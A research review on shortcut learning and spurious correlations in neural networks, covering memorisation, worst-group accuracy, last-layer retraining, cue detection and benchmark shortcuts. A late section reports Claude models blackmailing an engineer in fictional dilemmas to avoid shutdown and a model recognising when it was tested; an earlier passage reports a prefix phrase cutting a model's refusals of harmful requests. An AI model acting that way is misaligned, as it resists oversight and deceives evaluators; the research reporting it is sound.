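In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how much a network can memorise. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with random ones, which left no rule to learn, and trained several standard networks without changing any settings. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.65 million parameters, fitted all the random labels but scored 9.8% on test images, about chance. The same network also fitted all the true labels, and scored 85.8%. Training on random labels took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

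They also prove that a network with one hidden layer can fit any labels for n examples with d inputs each, using only 2n + d parameters:

1. A single set of d weights turns each example into one number. Almost any choice of weights gives n different numbers, which put the examples in order.
2. Each of n hidden units has its own threshold and is active only for examples above it. The first threshold lies below all the examples, the second between the first and second examples, and so on.
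3. The first unit's output weight gives the first example its label. The second unit's weight then corrects the second example without affecting the first, and the process continues to the last example.

For CIFAR-10 this comes to about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

These results count against the idea that networks generalise because they can express only simple rules. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, a learner limited to simple rules should do badly on random labels even in training. Penalties on the weights do not explain generalisation either. The Inception network scored 89.1% with a weight penalty and randomly cropped training images, and still scored 85.8% without either.

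### Extra parameters and minority groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that extra parameters can lower accuracy on minority groups. They trained networks of increasing width to recognise blond hair, giving each of the four groups the same total weight in the training objective. Average accuracy rose with width, but worst-group accuracy fell from 74.4% for the narrowest network to below 40% for networks that fitted every training image. On Waterbirds, they trained a classifier on random combinations of a fixed network's features. Worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with 90 combinations and at most 57.6% with enough combinations to fit every training image.

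The large models did worst on the smallest groups, although they had labelled every training image in those groups correctly. Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how many examples the network must memorise under each rule. Suppose there are 3,000 training examples, 10% of them in the minority groups. The cue is perfectly clear, but the intended feature is noisy and points to the wrong label 16% of the time. A network that relies on the cue must memorise the 300 minority examples, while one that relies on the intended feature must memorise about 480 examples across all groups. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, and gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, so a large network relies on the cue. A small network cannot memorise the exceptions, and because the minority groups count for half of the loss under the reweighted objective, it does better with the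 intended feature.

They prove a version of this for linear classifiers with many noise inputs, which the classifier can use to memorise examples. The squared weight norm needed to fit the data grows with the size of the minority if the classifier uses the cue, and with the size of the whole training set if it doesn't. This suggests one source of the geometric skew that Nagarajan and colleagues observed but did not explain. In simulations, extra parameters stopped hurting the worst-performing group when the researchers made the cue uninformative or the groups equal in size.

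If this argument is right, discarding most of the majority examples should help. Unlike giving minority examples more weight, this can change the largest-margin classifier, because a classifier that ignores the cue then has to memorise fewer examples. For the blond-hair task, the researchers kept only 3.4% of the training set, with equal numbers from each group. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, about 10 points above the best small network trained on all the data, and average accuracy was about the same.

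### When larger networks do better

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, reached a more favourable conclusion using ERM without group weights. On Waterbirds, a pretrained 152-layer network had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained 18-layer network. Larger pretrained language models also did better on the worst group in the sentence-pair task. Size made little difference on two tasks with celebrity photographs, or when training started from random weights.

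| Study | Objective | What grew | Effect on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, hair colour | Equal weight for each group | Network width | Worse |
| Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds | Equal weight for each group | Features computed from a fixed network | Worse |
| Sagawa and colleagues, both tasks | ERM | Same as above | Poor at every size |
| Sagawa and colleagues, both tasks | ERM on equal-sized groups | Same as above | Better |
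| Pham and colleagues, Waterbirds and sentence pairs | ERM | Pretrained network | Better |
| Pham and colleagues, celebrity photographs | ERM | Pretrained network | Little change |
| Pham and colleagues, random starting weights | ERM | Whole network | Little change |

These findings are compatible because the reweighted objective discourages a small network from using the shortcut, and extra parameters weaken this effect by letting the network memorise the exceptions. ERM discourages the shortcut much less, so there is less of this effect for extra parameters to weaken. The gains from larger pretrained networks may come from better features rather than the number of parameters. When Pham and colleagues widened only the last layer, the worst-group error on Waterbirds stayed at around 50% beyond 1,000 features.

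Making a network larger does not by itself stop it from learning accidental correlations in its training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines three versions of the language model Tülu 3, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. All three had learned accidental patterns from those examples, such as leaving out the usual introductory sentence when a request contained "Write a Python function". The smallest version followed the patterns most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

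A model can score better in-distribution while relying more on a shortcut, as *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for regularised linear regression.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a network's earlier layers already recognise birds well, changing its last layer could be enough to correct it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with the method they call deep feature reweighting:

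1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced data. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and fix the weights of all the others.
3. Collect a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group, and compute their features with the fixed layers.
4. Train a new linear classifier on these features, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore irrelevant ones. Repeat this with ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

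On Waterbirds, this retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Group DRO, which used group labels for the whole training set, scored 91.4% on the worst group. On the blond-hair task, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. The gain on the sentence-pair task was smaller, from 65.9% to 74.7%.

The researchers also looked for the intended features directly by replacing the scenery in the test images with plain grey.

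| Training birds on the matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds could recognise birds when the scenery was removed. *ExMap*, by contrast, reports a fall to 44.2%, so the result may depend on how the scenery is removed and how the network was trained. These networks also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. They may therefore have learned the useful features from ImageNet and retained them during training on Waterbirds.

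Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from random weights on images like those of Shah and colleagues, which stack a simple digit above a harder picture. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the digit matched the label in every training image, recovery still worked if the lower picture was another digit or an item of clothing, even though the original network had scored 0% on its worst group. It failed if the lower picture was a car or a truck. The intended feature is therefore sometimes, but not always, available in a network that does not use it. LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose XOR theorem describes a cue that suppresses the intended feature, point out that theory does not yet justify assuming that networks learn both the cue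 and the intended feature.

### The need for balanced data

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that retraining the last layer on held-out images gave no improvement over standard training (empirical risk minimisation, ERM) when the groups had the same proportions as in the training set, and large gains when they were better balanced. Earlier reports had suggested that retraining on unbalanced held-out data could help. The experiments did not support the team's first explanation, which was that features of unseen images are less tightly clustered by class than features of training images, and that this helps the new layer find a better boundary. Some methods that seem to work without group labels balance the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images that the original network misclassifies.

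Balanced data therefore supply the information about which feature to use. A developer who does not know the cue cannot easily collect such data.

### Features that the last layer cannot separate

Retraining the last layer, even on balanced data, may not remove the network's reliance on the cue. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that retraining could improve performance on the worst group in medical data but left the networks susceptible to spurious correlations.

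In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trace part of the problem to averaging each filter's responses over the whole picture. The same step kept the convolutional network in the stars-and-moons experiment from learning the location rule. In pictures with a digit above a photograph, the same filter often responded to both, at different positions. Averaging combined these responses into a single number, so no weight in the last layer could keep one without the other.

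To measure the mixture, they swapped either the digit or the photograph for one from another image and recorded how much the network's output changed. The photograph, which was the intended feature, accounted for 69.9% of the total change after ordinary training and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. They then replaced the plain average with a small module that sets the weight of each position in each picture. After they trained this module and the last layer on balanced images, the photograph's share was 95.2%, close to the 95.6% for a network trained without the misleading correlation. In these pictures, the filters' responses contained the intended feature before averaging. But the test favoured the method because the cue and the intended feature never overlapped. Weighting positions would help less with a cue such as colour, which can cover the object.

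Experiments on shape and texture also suggest that the last layer explains only part of the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures without their original texture. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those pictures raised that share to 81.4%.

### Feature contamination

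In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence that poor generalisation can come from the features themselves. They used CLIP and other robust pretrained models as teachers. For each teacher, they trained a student network of the same design, from random weights, to reproduce the teacher's internal features. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's features using ordinary training images, and tested both classifiers on familiar and shifted data.

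The students did about as well as their teachers on familiar data but much worse on shifted data. On the shifted versions of ImageNet, they closed only about half the gap in effective robustness between standard models and the teachers. They closed even less of it on wildlife photographs and on DomainNet, a collection of pictures in several styles. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that spurious correlations in the teacher's features cannot explain the students' larger drop, because such correlations should have affected teacher and student alike.

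They propose a mechanism in which a network learns background features that have no correlation with the label. In their model, a hidden unit comes to respond mostly to one class, and only inputs that activate the unit change its weights. If the classes are equally common and activation is roughly independent of a particular background feature, the pull on that feature's weight is proportional to

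(share of own class that activates the unit − share of other class that does) × average value of the background feature

Suppose a unit responds to 90% of cows and 10% of horses, and the background feature averages 0.5 for both. The net contribution to the unit's background weight is (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.4, so the weight grows even though the background doesn't distinguish cows from horses. In a linear network, the unit responds to every input, so the contributions from the two classes cancel.

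The background weight does little harm while the background stays familiar. Suppose the cow contributes 1 to the unit's sum and the background contributes 0.6, for a total of 1.6. If the background contributes −1.2 under new conditions, the sum falls to −0.2 and the unit outputs zero, so the network loses the evidence from the cow. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can reach almost zero error on familiar data with such units and still fail when the background shifts. The background does not predict the label, so it is not a spurious feature, and the failure does not come from learning a shortcut.

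The evidence that this explains the students' failure is weaker. In deep networks, the researchers found units that responded to only a few classes, as the theory predicts. When they added a red border, unrelated to the label, to CIFAR-10 pictures, the colour also appeared in visualisations of what the network had learned. But thin coverage could also explain the students' failure, because a student that copies its teacher only on photographs has no information about how the teacher responds to drawings. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues reject the idea that CLIP's exposure to similar images explains the gap, citing the experiment that removed images close to the test set. But accuracy on drawings fell sharply in the later experiment that removed whole styles, which weakens their argument.

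They also conjecture that pretraining on diverse data keeps the background features but arranges them linearly, so that a change in the background interferes less with the object. Uselis and colleagues found that features become more linearly factored as coverage increases, which is consistent with the conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

### Editing internal features without retraining

If a network already contains the intended feature in a separable form, removing the cue from its features should correct the network without changing its weights. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) tried this with image networks in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a list of features as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time, then reconstructs the original list. The researchers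 set the 1% of entries most strongly correlated with the cue to zero and passed the reconstructed features to the unchanged last layer.

The tests used Waterbirds and a set of skin images in which coloured bandages appear with half of the benign tumours but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. The table compares the method's worst-group accuracy with that of last-layer retraining, using 25 or 200 labelled images per group.

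| Task and network | No correction | Editing, 25 images | Retraining, 25 images | Editing, 200 images | Retraining, 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| Skin, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |

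The first row is good evidence that the 50-layer ResNet50 could already recognise malignant tumours and that the bandages were overriding this ability. Editing also needed far fewer labelled images than retraining. It worked less well in AlexNet, an older and shallower network. AlexNet may not have learned the intended features well, or the autoencoder may have failed to separate them from the cue, and a failed edit is consistent with either explanation.

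Correcting language models in this way has been harder. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter language model that read hospital notes and decided which of 16 diseases a patient had. Changing one word that gave the patient's gender changed the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, although gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Two existing methods that add a correction to the model's internal activations hardly helped. On the same test notes, one fixed 3 more answers than it broke, and the other fixed 19 more than it broke.

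Their own method corrected 146 more answers than it made wrong on those notes. It measures the model's preference for "yes" or "no" at successive layers and adjusts the scores of the two answers in the output. It strengthens a preference that grows through the layers, may shift the scores against one that does not grow, and leaves the answer unchanged if the preference reverses. On the full test set, it corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong. For hypertension, it reduced the share of answers that changed with gender from 53.5% to 38.0%.

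The remaining 38.0% shows that the model still relied heavily on gender. In many of the correctable cases, the model already favoured the right answer internally but generated a different one. The right answer was therefore available inside the model, but these errors may have had little to do with gender. Unlike the edits to the image networks, the method does not identify or remove the cue.

### An experiment to separate the two accounts

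The most direct test is to train the features and the last layer on different data. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) come close to this in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They built a balanced dataset, in which the cue did not predict the label, and a skewed version, in which the cue matched the label in 127 of every 128 images. They then trained some layers of each network on the balanced images and the others on the skewed ones. The table shows the results for an 18-layer network on a version of Waterbirds. The two middle figures are calculated from the share of the increase in error that the paper reports for each part of the network.

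| Data for the earlier layers | Data for the last layer | Error on balanced test images |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | 2.1% |
| Balanced | Skewed | about 2% |
| Skewed | Balanced | about 7% |
| Skewed | Skewed | 18.2% |

Training the last layer on balanced data removed about two thirds of the extra error, which supports the view that much of the error comes from how the last layer weighs the features. But training the earlier layers on balanced data removed almost all of it, probably because their features then contained too little information about the background for the last layer to use. Across four network designs and three datasets with the same degree of skew, training the last layer on balanced data removed 67% to 88% of the extra error. The rest came from the features, even though these networks had started from ImageNet weights.

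The test would be more decisive if the networks started from random weights, so that ImageNet could not supply the intended features. It would also help to repeat the teacher and student experiment with new last layers trained on labelled images from the shifted data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained theirs only on familiar images, so they could not tell whether the students lacked useful features or merely gave them the wrong weights. If the students then matched their teachers on separate test images from the shifted data, the problem would be the original last-layer weights. If they still fell behind with plenty of labelled images, the problem would be the features. In the first case, a hospital might be able to adapt a network with a modest set of labelled local scans. In the second, it would need to retrain the earlier layers as well.

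## Whether today's pretrained models still fail, and whether tests reveal it

Most developers now start from a foundation model, a network that someone else has trained on a very large dataset, instead of training the earlier layers themselves. They then add a new last layer or train the model further for their own task. If the foundation model relies on a misleading cue, every system built on it may rely on that cue too.

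### Image models trained without labels

Many foundation models learn without class labels. CLIP learns to match pictures with their text, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture, such as two crops. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined these three models and PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and captions.

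A model without labels makes no classification to explain, so the researchers explained its similarity judgements. The model turns each image into a list of features. To compare two images, it multiplies each feature's value in one by its value in the other and adds up the products. A method called BiLRP works backwards through the layers and divides this total among pairs of regions, one from each image:

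contribution of regions i and j = Σₖ rₖ(i) × sₖ(j)

Here rₖ(i) is the part of feature k that comes from region i of the first image, and sₖ(j) is the part that comes from region j of the second. Suppose a feature is 3 in one X-ray, with 2 from printed text and 1 from the lungs. In another X-ray it is 2, with 1.5 from text and 0.5 from the lungs. The product is 6, of which text paired with text contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 and lungs paired with lungs contribute only 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

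PubMedCLIP represented X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because of such text. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's features, using images from a large NIH collection with no COVID-19 cases and a smaller, more varied collection that included patients with and without COVID-19. Averaged over the two classes, the classifier scored 88.6% on the test set but only 75.2% on images from the smaller collection. In that collection, it wrongly classified 40% of the patients without COVID-19 as having it, although this figure is based on only 25 images.

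The general-purpose models had other weaknesses. CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. In pictures of fish, all three models responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. The table shows how classifiers trained on the models' features performed when the logo appeared on every truck image, or when every fish image included a person.

| Source of the features | Trucks, ordinary test | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish, ordinary test | Fish, people in every image |
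|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these cues more to the training method than to the data. Reading the text in a picture often helps CLIP find the matching caption, and two crops from the middle of a fishing photograph are likely to show the same person. Their explanation supports the second view, that training favours whatever is easiest to learn. The evidence is inconclusive because CLIP also trained on different pictures from the other two models.

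The losses are small compared with the 37-point gap on Waterbirds, but the same weakness can recur in many products built on one pretrained model. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, calls such models a single point of failure. A repair to the model can also carry over to those products. When the researchers removed the filters that responded most to text in one early layer of CLIP, accuracy on trucks with the logo returned to 85.0%.

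### Models that answer questions about pictures

Multimodal language models take pictures and text as input and answer in words. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) looked for cues that mislead five of these models. They used GPT-4 to list things that often appear near each type of object, such as a road near a fire hydrant, and an object detector to rank photographs by how clearly they showed each cue. They then asked each model whether it could see the object, and compared its answers on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked photographs.

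The table gives the share of "yes" answers on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, for the cue with the largest effect on each object.

| Model | Object and cue | Object without cue | Cue without object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters) | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 (11 billion) | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
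| LLaVA-v1.6 (7 billion) | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

All five models missed more objects when the cue was absent and falsely detected more when it was present. Qwen3.5, a small model from February 2026, had the smallest gaps here, but on ImageNet photographs without the object, its false-positive rate was 18.8% with the cue and 1.9% without it.

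These gaps are probably somewhat overestimated, because picking the strongest of many candidate cues also picks up some chance variation. A comparison with random rankings indicates that chance does not entirely explain the gaps. Some of the missed objects may also have been harder to see, since a fire hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or worse lit than one on a street.

Instructions did little to help. When Hosseini and colleagues told Qwen2-VL which cue was the most misleading for each object, its false sightings on photographs with the cue fell from 9.5% to 4.8%, but it also missed more real objects, and the gap in recognition grew from 6.2 to 8.1 points. Simple classifiers trained on features from an image encoder, which processes the picture before the language model receives it, had an average gap of about 6 points. At least part of the problem therefore arises before the language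 model processes the image.

### Sentence patterns in place of meaning

In text, the order of parts of speech can act as a cue. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, name, verb. If most geography questions in the training data share this pattern and most food questions have another, a model can reduce its loss by using the pattern to predict the topic and the kind of answer, without using what the words mean.

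Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* by further training three OLMo-2 language models on 21,606 factual statements. Each relation, such as a place and its country or a book and its genre, had its own sentence pattern. The table shows how often the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed statements correctly.

| Wording of the test sentence | Pattern trained for that relation | Pattern from another relation |
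|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same types | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new pattern | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with their opposites made no difference as long as the pattern was familiar. But the pattern alone was not enough, since random words reduced accuracy to 13%. A larger model did not help, because the drop in the first row was 51 points with 1 billion parameters and 54 points with 13 billion.

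The design made this result likely. To remove other hints, the researchers used neutral sentences that stated only that two things were associated. Only the pattern and its wording then indicated which relation a sentence was about, so a country statement in the genre pattern had no clear right answer. The experiment shows that language models can learn sentence patterns as cues. It is weaker evidence that they prefer patterns to meaning when both are available.

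Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in released models, using the task of classifying tweets by sentiment. For each model, they separated the question formats it had answered correctly from those it had not, and then replaced words with synonyms. Accuracy was 85% on the first group and 48% on the second for OLMo-2-7B, and 69% and 36% for GPT-4o. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both. This sorting explains some of these gaps, because a model that fails a question will often fail a close variant of it, whatever the reason. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on the dataset, and the study did not include reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

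In a further experiment on safety, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when the researchers put a phrase before them from a reasoning dataset that contained no refusals. When the researchers replaced the phrase with synonyms in the same sentence pattern, the model refused 35.7%, so the exact wording mattered much more than the pattern.

### Causal reasoning and worked steps

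In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) studied newer models and examined CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes which variables affect which others and gives some probabilities. Because the program can produce new questions, a model cannot pass by memorising old ones.

It can still learn patterns in the program's output. For many questions about a treatment's effect, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" almost always gives the right answer. A random forest, an older method that combines many simple decision trees, reached 87% using only superficial properties of the text.

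Clarke and colleagues then fine-tuned four language models that had probably not seen CLADDER. The models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters and initially scored 52% to 64%, compared with about 50% for guessing. All four exceeded 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. They improved at about the same rate despite their different sizes, which is more consistent with learning simple patterns than with learning to reason about causes.

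The researchers also tested frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Recent reasoning models regularly score above 90% on CLADDER. Deleting the background and the description of the causal links lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Without probabilities that the calculation needed, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 had always answered one question correctly, but after "hard-working" was changed to "working", it answered wrongly almost every time.

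On CounterBench, a separate set of causal questions with abstract variable names, the frontier models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely scored high on CLADDER because they had learned its patterns from copies of the data online. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because the training data are not public.

The random forest trained on CLADDER scored 79.1% on CounterBench, which does not fit the simplest version of that explanation. Some superficial patterns therefore carry over from one benchmark to the other, and if the frontier models had learned them, they should have done well on CounterBench too. They may have learned different patterns. The deletion tests are also less decisive than they look, since a model that reasons well could often guess the missing causal links correctly. There is good evidence that CLADDER scores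 overstate causal reasoning, but it does not establish how the frontier models reached their answers.

Writing out intermediate steps does not necessarily prevent shortcuts. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes experiments that planted cues in the worked steps. In one, an intermediate result always matched the final answer during training. In another, the answer depended on whether its position in the text was odd or even. Once the experimenters broke these links, models trained to write out their steps usually gave the answer that the cue indicated. A recursive model, which works on one part of the problem at a time, remained accurate, but the cue was outside the text it could access.

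### Success in unfamiliar environments

The strongest contrary evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test whose environments are designed to be new to the models. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) introduced the test and reported that people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup by November. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize results in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

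An improvement this large in eight months makes it hard to argue that large models fail whenever a task is unfamiliar. It also makes most of the results above an outdated guide to what the best models can do, since GPT-4o-mini and OLMo-2 are far weaker.

The new models may have succeeded because they are better at working out unfamiliar rules, or because their developers trained them on many similar environments after the test came out. In the second case, the success would support the fourth view and depend on the range of environments used in training. The 30-point gap between Astra's two scores also indicates that the setup still matters.

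ARC-AGI-3 measures whether a model can solve a new task, not whether it relies on a shortcut in a familiar one. Shah and colleagues' networks ignored complex features they could learn, and a very capable model could likewise depend on an easy cue wherever its training data contain one.

### How far alignment training carries over

Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, even in situations they did not foresee, so it is a practical test of generalisation beyond the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, including one in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

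The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of further training, averaged over three such dilemmas. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with good ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
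| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two methods did equally well on these tests, but the model trained to give advice did better on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same limitation. Anthropic had trained it on artificial dilemmas similar to the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from that training.

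Like a shortcut, a rule such as "behave well in situations like these" fits the training examples and passes a test similar to them. Sonnet 4.5 may also have scored well because signs of a test cued it to behave well. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes work at Anthropic that found the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested.

Kutasov and colleagues trace the original misbehaviour mainly to gaps in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations without tools, while the dilemmas required the model to use tools. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the model did not need to use the tools. This resembles the coverage experiments, in which adding a missing combination helped more than adding examples of familiar ones.

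Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the examples used in alignment training do not alone determine what a model learns. They trained models on documents about intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then learn different values, depending on the earlier documents.

Alignment training sometimes generalises beyond the situations it covers. Training on giving advice improved behaviour when taking action, which is a very different task. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Those experiments used older models, but poor generalisation remains a problem. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment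 training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Altered tests and explanations

The most direct way to detect a shortcut is to change the suspected cue and see whether the answers change, but this works only if someone suspects the right cue. CLADDER's makers replaced the nouns in their questions with nonsense words and found almost no change in accuracy, which seemed to rule out superficial cues. Clarke and colleagues later found patterns in the numbers and phrasing. An earlier survey of benchmarks had ranked CLADDER among those least vulnerable to such shortcuts.

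Explanation methods do not require anyone to guess in advance which irrelevant cue a model relies on. BiLRP revealed CLIP's reliance on text without a list of possible cues or a record of where the images came from. But a person still has to recognise that the highlighted region is irrelevant, and the explanation has to make the cue visible.

Kauffmann and colleagues studied a factory inspection system that detected defects by comparing a photograph of a product with photographs of intact ones. A map of the pixels that influenced the system mostly highlighted the real defects, with some unexplained contribution from the background. The researchers found the source only when they broke the explanation down by fineness of detail as well as by position. The system was reacting to very fine detail unrelated to defects.

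Switching to a different method of shrinking the photographs improved their quality but removed this detail, and the share of defective products that the system missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the images before analysis prevented nearly all of the loss in performance.

In a newer method, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a system to describe a language model's internal activity in ordinary language (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* recommends using the system to generate hypotheses that investigators then check independently. This seems right, because a fluent description can be wrong.

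### Automatic search in text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both the guessing and the checking for programs that classify text:

1. A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that is either true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
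3. A further test checks whether the classifier gives that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the right answer the same. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops clearly, the pattern counts as a shortcut.

They applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained on the sentence-pair task. Of the ten patterns that passed the second step, the last step confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The confirmed patterns included known cues such as negation and words shared by both sentences. The most instructive rejected pattern had "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of its label by ten, but neither model relied on it, so a search based only on correlations would have wrongly flagged it.

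Film review classification served as a control, because opinion words predict a review's label by their meaning and are not shortcuts. The search tested 13 such patterns and correctly confirmed none as shortcuts, but this check used only one model and one training run.

In a dataset of toxic comments, researchers already knew of eight identity groups whose mention can mislead a classifier. The search found six but missed "male" and "female", while a simpler search for individual words found none. Retraining BERT's last layer with groups based on the discovered patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% reported for hand-labelled groups.

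Even the confirmed effects are approximate. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 rewritten examples, and 94 kept the right answer. When several patterns occurred together, the rewriting removed them all at once, so the measured effect could be larger than any one pattern's contribution.

### Automatic search in sound

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, tested a search on classifiers with a known possible cue. They trained each classifier on recordings in which the target sound always occurred with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. They then tested it on recordings with and without the second sound. Each score below is the mean of the accuracy on recordings with the target sound and the accuracy on those without it, so guessing gives 50%.

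| Target and possible cue | Score with cue | Score without cue | Shortcut learned? | What the search reported about the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Yes | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Yes | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Yes | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Yes | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | No | Nothing |

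The other recordings were the same in both tests, so the whole change came from the target recordings. For liquid sounds, accuracy on those recordings fell by about 54 points, twice the drop in average accuracy.

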